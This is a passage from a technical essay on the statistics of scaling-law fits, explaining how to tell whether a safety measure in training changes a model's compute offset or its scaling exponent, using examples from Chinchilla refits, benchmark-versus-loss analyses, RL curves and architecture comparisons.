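The four-budget experiment measures the offset more precisely than the exponent if the offset is taken at the average budget, about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs, where the errors in the height and the slope of a line are independent. The half-width on the log ratio of the two losses there is t(4)·σ·√(2/4) = 0.0098, or about 1% of the loss. With an exponent of 0.050, 1% of the loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 in compute. The experiment can therefore measure the compute penalty inside its own range to within roughly 20%, but it provides little evidence about whether the penalty grows.

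The factor A is much less certain because, with C in FLOPs, it refers to a budget of one FLOP. Estimating it means extending the fitted line back almost twenty orders of magnitude from the data, which magnifies any error in the slope. In the example, the half-width on the log of A′/A is 0.43, so the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way, compared with 1% in the middle of the data. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from slope error, so the estimates of log A and α within each series have a correlation of 0.9997.

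Two research groups could therefore publish very different values of A for curves that almost coincide over the range where anyone has trained a model. Conversely, finding that A′ equals A to within the error bars does not establish how the curves compare at the scale of a real training run. Reporting the ratio of losses at a reference budget C₀ near the middle of the experimental range avoids both problems.

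Choshen and colleagues found a related pattern across model families. When they plotted the factor against the exponent for model size, the points fell close to a line, and three combinations of the five fitted parameters accounted for 99.49% of the variation. They suggest scaling laws may have fewer free parameters than the usual formula. That may be right, but some of this pattern would appear anyway if families had similar losses at ordinary sizes and the factor referred to a model with one parameter.

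### How the floor trades against the exponent

The straight-line calculation leaves out the floor, E. Including it makes the exponent even harder to estimate, because over a short range a curve with a high floor and a steep exponent looks much like one with a low floor and a shallow exponent.

The running example, which has a true floor of 1.52 nats and a true exponent of 1/6, shows how closely they match. We can fix the floor at various wrong values and fit the other two parameters to the noise-free losses at the same four budgets.

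| Assumed floor (nats) | Fitted exponent | Largest misfit at the four budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.3% of the loss |
| 1.30 | 0.133 | 0.1% |
| 1.52 (true) | 0.167 | none |
| 1.80 | 0.249 | 0.3% |

With 0.5% scatter, a researcher could not choose among these rows. The exponent could be anywhere within a fourfold range, and the data would not show whether the loss has a floor.

The same trade-off appeared in the best-known replication in the field. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) wanted to check the fit published by Hoffmann's team but did not have the data. They extracted it from a figure in that team's paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the dot's colour. This gave 245 runs. The main analysis leaves out five that had very high losses and fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter.

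| | Without the five runs | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.82 (standard error 0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| Exponent for tokens, q | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| Factor for tokens | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| Exponent for compute, α | 0.178 | 0.196 |

The last row follows from the formula α = pq/(p + q). Five of the 245 runs raised the floor, steepened the exponent and multiplied the token factor by six. The two fits still agree closely for real models. At 10 billion tokens, the floor plus the token term is 2.28 nats in one and 2.27 in the other. The standard error on the factor, 61,650, is large mostly because the unit is one token.

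In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, with the standard procedure, then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. The most and least optimistic of these differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss well beyond the data. Some of that spread reflects poor optimisation, because the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% higher than the best possible. But better optimisation does not remove the ambiguity. On artificial data, two curves with fitting errors provably within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of 75. For a simple curve, the near-best values of E, A and α formed a long, bent region in which the three move together. The analysis takes each measured loss as given, so seed noise adds further uncertainty.

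In a safety comparison, if the researcher fits a separate floor for each series, a worse exponent can appear as a higher floor, or the reverse. The two have very different consequences for a developer who keeps scaling. Fitting one shared floor makes the exponent estimates more stable, but it assumes that the safety measure doesn't change the floor.

### Choices made while fitting

Scaling curves are often fitted badly, though everything so far has assumed a good fit. The original Chinchilla paper gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues resampled their 240 runs 4,000 times, refitted the curve each time, and got an interval about 50 times as wide. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have needed about 600,000 training runs, while the Chinchilla team had probably done fewer than 500.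 One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had stopped early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. It also stopped early on the resampled data, when the parameters had barely moved from their starting values, so the estimates came out nearly the same each time and the interval was too narrow.

Rounding also introduced error. The paper printed the token exponent as 0.28, but its source files have 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, that rounding alone changes the token term by 13%.

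*(Mis)Fitting* suggests that other papers could contain similar undetected mistakes. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 23 do not describe how they fitted their curves and only 19 come with analysis code. Those that state their number of data points used between four and several hundred, mostly fewer than 50. The team also refitted three sets of runs, including one of its own, changing one decision at a time. Nearly every decision affected the results, including the range of model sizes, the fitting algorithm and its starting point. When they started the algorithm from the published Chinchilla parameters, it returned almost exactly the same law, although a search from thousands of starting points found a better fit to the same data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) isolates this source of error by refitting each law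 30 times to identical data, changing only the random seed of the fitting program.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original Chinchilla analysis in several ways and found that its advice on dividing compute between model size and data still held. Testing that advice requires less precision than detecting a difference of 0.005 between two exponents, because the loss changes little near the best division.

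### Tuning only one of the two series

A longer experiment reduces random error, but not a bias that changes with scale. The most likely source of such a bias is the training settings, or hyperparameters, because the best settings depend on the size of the model. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In Li and colleagues' own runs, the best learning rate was 0.004 for models of 12 million parameters and 0.001 for models of a billion, and using a single rate for all sizes greatly changed the fitted laws. Pearce and Song saw a similar effect in five tiny models. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.58 with one untuned learning rate, and to the power 0.49 with the rate tuned for each size.

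In a safety comparison, the ordinary model usually has settings that many people have refined over years, and the constrained model inherits them. If these settings suit the constrained model slightly badly at every size, the safety measure's offset appears worse than it is. If the mismatch grows with model size, the exponent appears worse. Settings that had no effect on the constrained series' loss at the smallest budget but raised it by 1.4% at the largest would, over a budget range of 1.2 decades, produce the whole difference of 0.005 in the exponent. The points could still lie neatly on a line, so the confidence interval would not reveal the problem.

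The bias can also make the measure look better than it is, when its developers tune it carefully but use an existing baseline without tuning it. Part of the measured advantage is then luck. If tuning made no difference and losses varied by 0.5% between runs, the best of five runs would on average be 0.6% below the mean, which is equivalent to about 12% of the compute at an exponent of 0.050. Both series need the same number of tuning runs at each size, followed by a fresh run with the chosen settings.

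### When a test finds no difference

Even if the two fitted exponents in the four-budget experiment were identical, this would not establish that the measure leaves the exponent unchanged, because the interval for their difference would still run from −0.0095 to +0.0095. If the unconstrained exponent is 0.050, that interval includes both a penalty that grows 26-fold over six decades and one that shrinks ninefold.

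An ordinary significance test assumes that the slopes are equal and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it. Noisy data from a few small models seldom do, so a careless experiment is more likely than a careful one to "find" parallel lines. Someone who claims that a cost stays constant should have to give positive evidence that the slopes are equal.

An equivalence test can support a claim that two slopes are equal. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference in exponents that would be too small to matter. The test supports the claim only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Canale applies the idea to burden exponents, suggesting a margin of 0.1 around the value at which the burden keeps pace with the developer's budget. If the interval lies entirely below the margin, the burden grows more slowly than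 the budget; if entirely above, it grows faster; and if entirely inside, it keeps pace. Any other result is "undetermined". Canale's pilot estimated an exponent of 0.89 for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and the result was undetermined.

For a loss exponent, the margin can be set by the penalty a developer will tolerate. If the penalty may at most double over six decades and the unconstrained exponent is 0.050, the constrained exponent must be at least 0.0476, so the margin is 0.0024. The original four-budget design could never pass this test, even if the estimates agreed perfectly. Eight budgets over three decades would pass only with an extremely lucky result, and cutting the scatter to 0.1% would leave slightly more room. A developer who cares only about harm to the exponent can use a one-sided test, which reduces the bound for the original design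 from 0.0095 to 0.0073, still about three times the margin.

### Designing a better comparison

Pairing the runs reduces the scatter with the least extra compute. At each budget, the researcher trains both models with the same seed and data order and tests them on the same text, so that chance effects common to both cancel. The researcher then fits one line to the log ratio of the losses, ln(L′/L), against log compute, instead of fitting two curves and subtracting. The line's slope is the difference in exponents, and its height at the middle budget gives the offset.

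If the errors within each pair have a correlation of ρ, the log ratio has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.9, the half-width in the four-budget example falls from 0.0095 to 0.0047. But pairing leaves only four data points, which raises the multiplier back to 4.3, so below a correlation of about 0.6 the paired analysis is less precise than the unpaired one. Whether real pairs are correlated that strongly depends on the safety measure. A model with extra components cannot start from exactly the same weights as one without them, and removing documents from the training text disturbs the order of the rest. Repeating a few pairs at a small size would show how much of the random error the two runs share. Choshen and colleagues list scaling laws for the difference between two training choices as one of their open questions, and they note that the errors they measured may overstate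 the risk when both curves are wrong in the same direction.

Taking the log ratio does not remove the floor. A pure offset in reducible loss makes the raw-loss lines converge, so with a 5% offset in the running example, the slope of the log ratio over the four budgets would make the measure appear to improve the exponent by 0.002, which is most of the 0.0024 margin. Subtracting a floor from both losses first avoids this if the floor is right, but it makes the scatter about three times as large relative to the remaining loss. A sensible compromise is to repeat the analysis for several plausible floors and claim only what holds for all of them.

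The last precaution concerns how to compute the interval. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws new datasets at random from the original, with repeats, and refits the curve to each. If it draws individual runs or checkpoints, a fault that affects a whole model size, such as a badly chosen learning rate, appears in nearly every new dataset and the interval is too narrow. Canale therefore recommends resampling whole sizes as well as seeds and test questions. In an IsoFLOP sweep, the equivalent unit is the compute budget. Four budgets give only 35 distinct resamples, four of which contain a single budget and can't determine a slope, so the interval is crude.

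Leaving out one size at a time is simpler and shows whether a finding depends on a single model. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), a study of models that look up documents, combines this check with three seeds at each of three sizes. The prediction errors varied little between seeds on most benchmarks, but more on those that require reasoning.

Canale also suggests reporting the slope between each pair of neighbouring sizes. If these slopes drift steadily, the relationship is not a straight line, and an interval that assumes one is wrong however narrow it is. In the running example, the floor would make the raw-loss exponent fall from 0.066 between the two smallest budgets to 0.054 between the two largest. But at 0.5% scatter, each slope has a standard error of 0.008, so four budgets would usually be too few to detect this curvature.

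## Loss or benchmark error: how the measure changes the apparent cost

Customers pay for correct answers and working code, not for low loss, so developers usually judge a finished model by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A safety measure can appear to hurt performance a little when judged by loss and a lot when judged by benchmark scores, or the reverse. The effect can also look constant on one metric and growing on the other, even when both are measured on the same models.

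### From loss to accuracy

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into its accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

1. Take the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer to one question. Average loss does not determine this number, because it pools millions of tokens that mostly have nothing to do with the question.
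2. Convert it to an ordinary probability. This step loses nothing.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed answers. The score now depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one.
4. Count the question as correct if the right answer has the largest share. This discards the margin of victory or defeat.

Suppose a model gives the correct one of four answers a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the three wrong answers, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 nats in both cases.

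To measure the damage, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely the score on each question tracked training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. After step 3 only 40% did, and step 4 reduced the share further. Using the Brier score, which gives partial credit for confidence in the right answer, did not restore the correlation lost at step 3. Averaging over many questions doesn't restore it either. A shift of probability between two wrong answers matters only if one of them can beat the correct answer, so the shifts don't cancel.

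Loss also doesn't measure how the correct token ranks among a model's choices, which matters when the model writes its own answer. A token with a probability of 0.28 may be the model's first choice or its third. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the correct token is among a model's top k choices. In 24 models from four families, the negative logarithm of that frequency fell as a power of model size for k up to about 100. The paper also considers tasks that need N correct tokens in a row, where the success rate is the per-token rate raised to the power N if errors are independent. Raising the per-token rate from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore raises success on a 100-token answer from 0.003% to 37%, which looks like a sudden new ability. A safety measure that lowered the per-token rate from 0.99 to 0.985 would cut success from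 37% to 22%.

The negative logarithm of the success rate is easier to compare because, for an answer of N tokens, it is N times the per-token value. If a safety measure raises the per-token value by 5% at every size, the value for the whole answer also rises by 5%, and the exponent stays the same.

### One penalty at three points on a curve

Suppose accuracy on a four-choice benchmark follows

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(−2x)),

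where x is the number of decades of compute from the midpoint of the curve. Guessing scores 25%. If a safety measure has a constant compute penalty of 2, the constrained model's curve has the same shape but lies 0.30 decades to the right.

| x | Accuracy without the measure | Accuracy with it | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates | Gap in log-odds (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 28.6% | 27.0% | 1.6 | 1.02 | 0.60 (0.84) |
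| 0 | 62.5% | 51.5% | 11 | 1.29 | 0.60 (0.12) |
| 1.5 | 96.4% | 93.8% | 2.7 | 1.76 | 0.60 (0.22) |

A researcher whose models ran from x = −1.5 to the midpoint would see the gap grow sevenfold and might conclude that safety measures hurt performance more at larger scale. Another researcher, whose models started at the midpoint, would see the gap shrink by three quarters. The problem remains when the error rate is plotted on logarithmic axes, because the ratio of error rates rises throughout and makes a constant penalty look like a worse exponent.

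The last column uses the log-odds of accuracy after allowing for chance, ln[(accuracy − 0.25)/(1 − accuracy)], which equals 2x in this example. On this scale both series are straight lines, and the gap between them is constant. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits benchmark scores this way and reports that the result is similar to fitting an S-shaped curve to raw accuracy. If the lines have different slopes, b without the measure and b′ with it, the compute penalty grows as C^(b/b′ − 1), the same formula as for exponents of reducible loss.

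Changing the scale doesn't add information that is missing from the benchmark results. The standard errors in the table assume 1,000 questions and independent sampling errors for the two models. At x = −1.5, the standard error is larger than the gap. Asking both models the same questions would help somewhat, but a model's answers contain little information about its ability when it is mostly guessing.

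If a benchmark score depends only on loss, the compute penalty is the same whether it is calculated from loss or from benchmark error, because models with equal loss also have equal scores. If the two penalties differ by more than the noise, the safety measure has probably changed how loss translates into the skill the benchmark tests.

### Predicting scores from small models

How well loss predicts benchmark scores depends largely on how many tasks researchers average and how they choose them. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that average error fell as loss fell, following

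error = ε − k·e^(−γL),

where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. From small runs they predicted the average error of their largest model on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, although that model used 20 times as much compute as all the runs behind the prediction. The fitted curve is steeper at lower loss, so a constant gap in nats costs more and more accuracy as models improve.

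Gadre and colleagues selected the 17 tasks from 46, keeping a task only if at least one model of 154 million parameters scored ten points above chance. They found errors on individual tasks much harder to predict than the average error, and fitting the error curve took runs with about 11 times as much compute as fitting the loss curve. The relation between loss and error held only among models trained on the same data.

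Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks separately. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or jumped suddenly. The 39% may be slightly too pessimistic, because Lourie and colleagues counted sudden S-shaped rises as failures, and a suitable curve can sometimes predict them. An average over tasks chosen for their signal can still be smooth when many single tasks are not, but a developer who wants to know whether a safety measure harms a particular skill can't rely on an average.

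Small changes to the set-up also mattered. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave an irregular curve in one research group's data and a clean one in another's, where the models chose from a different number of answers. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in one dataset only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss.

Going through loss may itself be part of the problem. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from compute with

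−ln Q = A·C^(−α),

where Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. They fitted this to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicted twelve benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was about two points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science quiz, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting loss first and then accuracy gave errors about three times as large. The two-stage curves often fitted the small models better and still predicted the large ones worse.

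In this formula, a pure offset again gives a constant penalty of (A′/A)^(1/α). The formula has no floor to estimate because it assumes that unlimited compute brings perfect accuracy. That assumption fails when the answer key contains mistakes, and Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling on accuracy. The choice of formula can change the result of a safety comparison. If the benchmark followed the logistic curve in the table, the ratio of the two values of −ln Q would rise from 1.19 to 1.79 across the table's three rows, and a constant twofold penalty would look like a worse exponent.

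Researchers who can't afford to train their own series of models can use published ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Three combinations of scores accounted for about 97% of the variation, and one of them, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and scores on harder tasks followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against a weighted sum of the three combinations. They used these relationships to convert a model's score into the compute that a model from Meta's 2023 Llama-2 family would need to match it. This is close to a compute penalty measured against a common reference.

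The slopes differed greatly between families. Each tenfold increase in compute raised general ability by 0.52 for Llama-2 but by 0.17 for Pythia, an open research family. These families differ in data, architecture and much else, so nobody could attribute such a difference to one safety measure. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* that separate slopes for every family and benchmark make the model hard to interpret and its predictions poor. Their alternative uses a logistic curve with a guessing floor, as in the worked example, and gives every family the same slopes on model size and training tokens, so families can differ only in their starting ability. This may improve forecasts, but an analyst couldn't use it to test whether safe and ordinary families have different slopes, because it fits parallel lines whatever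 the data.

### When average loss misses the damage

Suppose mathematical text makes up 1% of the held-out data, and a safety measure raises the loss on it by 0.5 nats per token. The average loss rises by only 0.005 nats. In the running example at 10^20 FLOPs, that is 0.2% of the loss, less than half the 0.5% scatter assumed for a careful sweep. But the probability the model assigns to a typical ten-token step in a solution falls by a factor of about 150. If the measure also lowered the loss on everything else by 0.005 nats, the average would barely change.

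Loss can also exaggerate a cost, as in the earlier example of a deliberately removed subject. If loss rose by a constant 0.4 nats on cookie notices and other boilerplate, and these made up 5% of the held-out text, the average would rise by the same 0.02 nats. The loss curves would then imply a compute penalty of 1.18 at 10^20 FLOPs and 2.2 at 10^24, even though no user would be worse off.

Models with equal loss can perform differently even without such an obvious cause. In experiments on artificially generated text, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models did 2.0% to 6.9% better on later tasks than smaller models with the same pretraining loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero. Models with lower loss usually did better after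 further training, but in three of the five groups some models with lower loss did worse. A safety measure changes training at least as much as a different weight decay does, so similar reversals are possible.

How reliably loss reflects the cost of a safety measure depends on the kind of measure. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that training data strongly affected how training loss translated into loss on other tests, while architecture made little difference. Llama and Mamba models, which process text in different ways, performed similarly on later tests when trained on the same text. This suggests that loss is a more reliable guide to the cost of a new architecture than to the cost of removing documents from the training text. The study covered only standard training objectives, so the result may not extend to a measure that adds its own term to the objective.

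Changing the held-out text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored better when it was measured on computer code. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) needed losses on more than 200 validation sets to predict benchmark accuracy well, which suggests that a single average leaves out a lot of useful information.

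Soft scores, a compromise between loss and benchmark error, measure the probabilities that a model gives to a correct solution, without asking it to produce one. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. Loss on general web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement. A weighted combination of 80 soft scores on expert solutions reached 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose the weights. An existing method that weights the loss on expert solutions reached only 0.33, so using relevant text was not enough by itself. The 18 models came from six families and had different later training, so loss should do better on a matched pair. Still, a developer can measure soft scores on a hard task using small models that are far from being able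 to solve it.

### When small models score zero

Hard benchmarks are often the most relevant to users, but small models may fail every question on them, and their scores then barely constrain the curve. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give an example with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. An ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

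Their remedy is to give the models part of a worked solution, either the beginning or a version with some words hidden. They fit one curve to compute and the amount of help together, then use it to predict performance without help. Across several model families and three benchmarks, this reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. Another version lets a stronger model influence each token. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, it predicted the GSM8K score of a 10^23-FLOP model to within three points. But it needed several training runs for most compute budgets. With only the original seed at each budget, the average error was 10.2 points instead of 3.3.

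Adding hints to a benchmark could make it possible to compare small models with and without a safety measure when both would otherwise score zero. But the safety measure might change how well a model uses a hint, for example by making it follow instructions more closely. The hinted scores would then understate or overstate how much the measure lowers performance on the original task. Testing one larger pair of models without hints would help detect this.

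### Curves for reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers improve models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Researchers usually plot the reward or success rate against RL compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) introduced an S-shaped curve for this purpose:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

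R₀ is the score before RL, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. If a safety measure changes only C_mid, the compute penalty at every scale is the ratio of the C_mid values with and without the measure, as with a pure offset. A lower B acts like a worse exponent. A lower R_max acts like a higher loss floor, since no amount of RL compute makes up for it.

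Ceilings differed between methods, and early results could be misleading. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, longer outputs and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed early gains.

Many runs stop well before the ceiling, and over that range a straight line in the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-curve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) derives the line as a local approximation to the S-curve and uses it for most of its runs. Only the runs with 20-million-parameter models had enough data to determine the full S-curve.

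Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested a straight line and an S-curve on two training runs that started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over the first 200 steps, both curves fitted very closely and were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the run trained on mathematics stayed nearer the straight line. The run trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

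Two invented curves show how a safety comparison at low compute can miss a large difference at high compute. Both curves start at zero with B = 1. The unconstrained model has a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint at 100 units of compute, while the constrained model has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint at 75. At 10 units the models score 7.3% and 7.1%, a difference that few experiments could detect. At 1,000 units they score 73% and 56%.

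Averaging over tasks makes the curve's shape easier to see. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed five models for 12 hours as they learned from feedback in their environments. An S-curve in the logarithm of time fitted the average over 134 tasks almost perfectly, and far better than a straight line. The fit improved as the average included more tasks.

The unit of performance also matters in RL. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that average reward per episode did not improve smoothly, but that an Elo score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute and could be extrapolated over up to two orders of magnitude. Elo expresses differences in skill as log-odds of winning, so it is closely related to the log-odds scale for accuracy.

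### Choosing a measure to compare slopes

A benchmark can be as precise as loss, but only near the middle of its range. Noise is easier to compare across the two measures when it is converted into compute. With a raw-loss exponent of 0.050, a scatter of 0.5% in loss is equivalent to an error of about 10% in compute. In the worked example, the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark is also equivalent to about 10% at the midpoint, but to 22% at x = 1.5 and 62% at x = −1.5. Differences between training seeds add to these benchmark figures.

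In the example, that range covers only 2.6 orders of magnitude of compute, over which accuracy rises from 30% to 95%. Outside it, the log-odds are too noisy to help much in estimating a slope. Krajewski and colleagues similarly excluded scores less than five points above chance. A comparison over a wider range needs several benchmarks of increasing difficulty, or hints. Raw accuracy and the ratio of error rates are poor choices at any range, since both can show a trend even when the penalty is constant.

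Loss gives a signal at every model size, so it remains the best basis for comparing slopes, provided that researchers measure it separately in each retain domain (a subject in which the model should stay capable). Soft scores on correct solutions are a useful second series because they are closer to the skills users want and don't start at chance. Accuracy is most useful as a check on the largest pair of models, where it is least likely to be near chance. If loss in a subject gives a compute penalty of 1.3 for that pair and accuracy gives 2, with errors too small to explain the difference, the developer should plan for a penalty of 2 on that skill.

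## What other changes to training show: do they move the offset or the exponent?

Researchers have compared scaling curves for new architectures and training methods far more often than for safety measures. These comparisons give some idea of how often a change to training alters the exponent and how easily an experiment can produce a wrong answer.

### The 2017 finding

The view that most changes move only the offset goes back to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* by Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017). They trained models for translation, language, images and speech on increasingly large subsets of data, searched for the best model size for each subset, and plotted error against the amount of data. For word prediction they compared the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, with the recurrent highway network, which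 has a quite different internal structure. For both, raw loss fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.066. A four-layer LSTM did about 1.5% worse than a two-layer one but improved at the same rate as data increased. Two dissimilar speech recognisers also shared an exponent, 0.299.

The team wrote that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent". They concluded that researchers could compare architectures on small datasets and expect the same relative gains on large ones. If the same held for safety measures, a developer could estimate their cost once, on small models, and treat it as fixed.

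But equal exponents for data need not mean equal exponents for compute. Hestness and colleagues also compared two optimizers, the rules that turn each training step's errors into changes to the parameters. SGD uses one learning rate for all parameters, while Adam adapts the step for each. On character prediction, their data exponents were 0.0936 for SGD and 0.0954 for Adam, and Adam's loss was about 5% lower throughout. But the best model size grew as data to the power 0.78 with SGD and 0.92 with Adam. If compute is proportional to model size times data, the compute exponents are 0.0936/1.78 = 0.053 for SGD and 0.0954/1.92 = 0.050 for Adam. Adam's exponent is now the smaller one, and over a millionfold increase in SGD's compute, the compute Adam needs to match SGD's loss grows by a further factor of 2.2. This is only an illustration, since Hestness and colleagues chose model sizes for the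 lowest loss on each dataset, not for the best use of compute.

### From the LSTM to the transformer

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear exception to the 2017 finding. The team compared the LSTM with the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which can look back directly at earlier tokens. They also trained an older style of transformer, replacing four modern components with earlier versions. The models were small, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. For each architecture, the team tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model widths and fitted a rule for setting the rate at every size. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from the best losses and fitted a power law to the results from 10^16 FLOPs upwards.

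The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 (a raw loss of 5.3), and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 (a raw loss of 4.4). The table compares this result with the others, using the penalty formula for unequal exponents.

| Comparison | Exponents | Fitted to | Growth of the penalty over a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD and Adam (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.0936 and 0.0954 | Raw loss, by data | 1.3 |
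| Older and modern transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.089 and 0.093 | Reducible loss, by compute | 1.9 |
| LSTM and modern transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.067 and 0.093 | Reducible loss, by compute | About 210 |

The two ratios, 7.9 and 29, come from reading the fitted lines near or beyond the edge of the data. The transformer's line reaches 3.4 at about 10^15 FLOPs, below the range of the fit. The LSTM's line reaches 2.5 at several times 10^17 FLOPs, but the largest LSTM run used only about 10^17 by the C = 6ND approximation. The team got a ratio of 5.9 at the easier threshold when it used individual training curves instead. So the evidence that the gap grows is the difference between the two slopes.

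Gundlach and colleagues treat the older and modern transformers as differing by a constant factor, which they estimate at 1.33 from the fitted lines and 2.7 from individual training curves. But their confidence intervals for the exponents are narrower than 0.001 and rule out equal exponents. A difference of 0.004 would nearly double the penalty over six orders of magnitude. They reasonably expect tuning and the choice of floor to matter more than the statistical error, but if so, the experiment can't establish that the exponents are equal either.

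They also found little difference in slope between SGD and AdamW, the common modern version of Adam. In a separate test, AdamW was about 1.67 times as efficient as SGD. The SGD runs were unstable, and the team found them nearly impossible to scale with a batch size above 128.

Multiplying the gains measured separately for the four modern components gives a combined gain of 3.55, well above the 1.33 measured with all four together. Multiplying the penalties of separate safety measures could also give the wrong total, so a developer who adopts several should measure their combined penalty.

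In another of their examples, developers switched from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data to the Chinchilla rule, and the effect was not a simple change in exponent. The calculated gap between the rules narrows across the range that Kaplan's group tested and widens beyond it, reaching a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute. A safety measure whose recipe was worked out on small models could go wrong in the same way, with its penalty lowest at the scales where developers measured it.

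### What the floor of 1.9 does to the result

Two models with the same floor and the same raw loss also have the same reducible loss. Subtracting the floor therefore does not change how much compute each model needed to reach a given loss, but it does change the fitted slopes and every extrapolation made from them.

Gundlach and colleagues report that assumed floors between 1.6 and 2.2 make relatively little difference. This is because a higher floor raises both exponents, so the ratio between them changes less than either exponent does, as the slopes of their published curves near 3 × 10^16 FLOPs show.

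| Assumed floor (nats) | Transformer exponent | LSTM exponent | Growth of the gap per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 0.042 | 1.9 |
| 1.6 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 2.3 |
| 1.9 | 0.093 | 0.067 | 2.4 |
| 2.2 | 0.106 | 0.074 | 2.7 |

The gap grows in every row, so the basic finding does not depend on the exact floor. It depends more on the assumption that both architectures share one floor. An LSTM with the transformer's exponent and a floor about 0.9 nats higher would have the same slope in this range. The team's fit could not have produced such a floor, because it allowed only values between 1.3 and 2.2. Still, the fitted floor for the LSTM was near 1.9, below the upper limit, which counts against this explanation.

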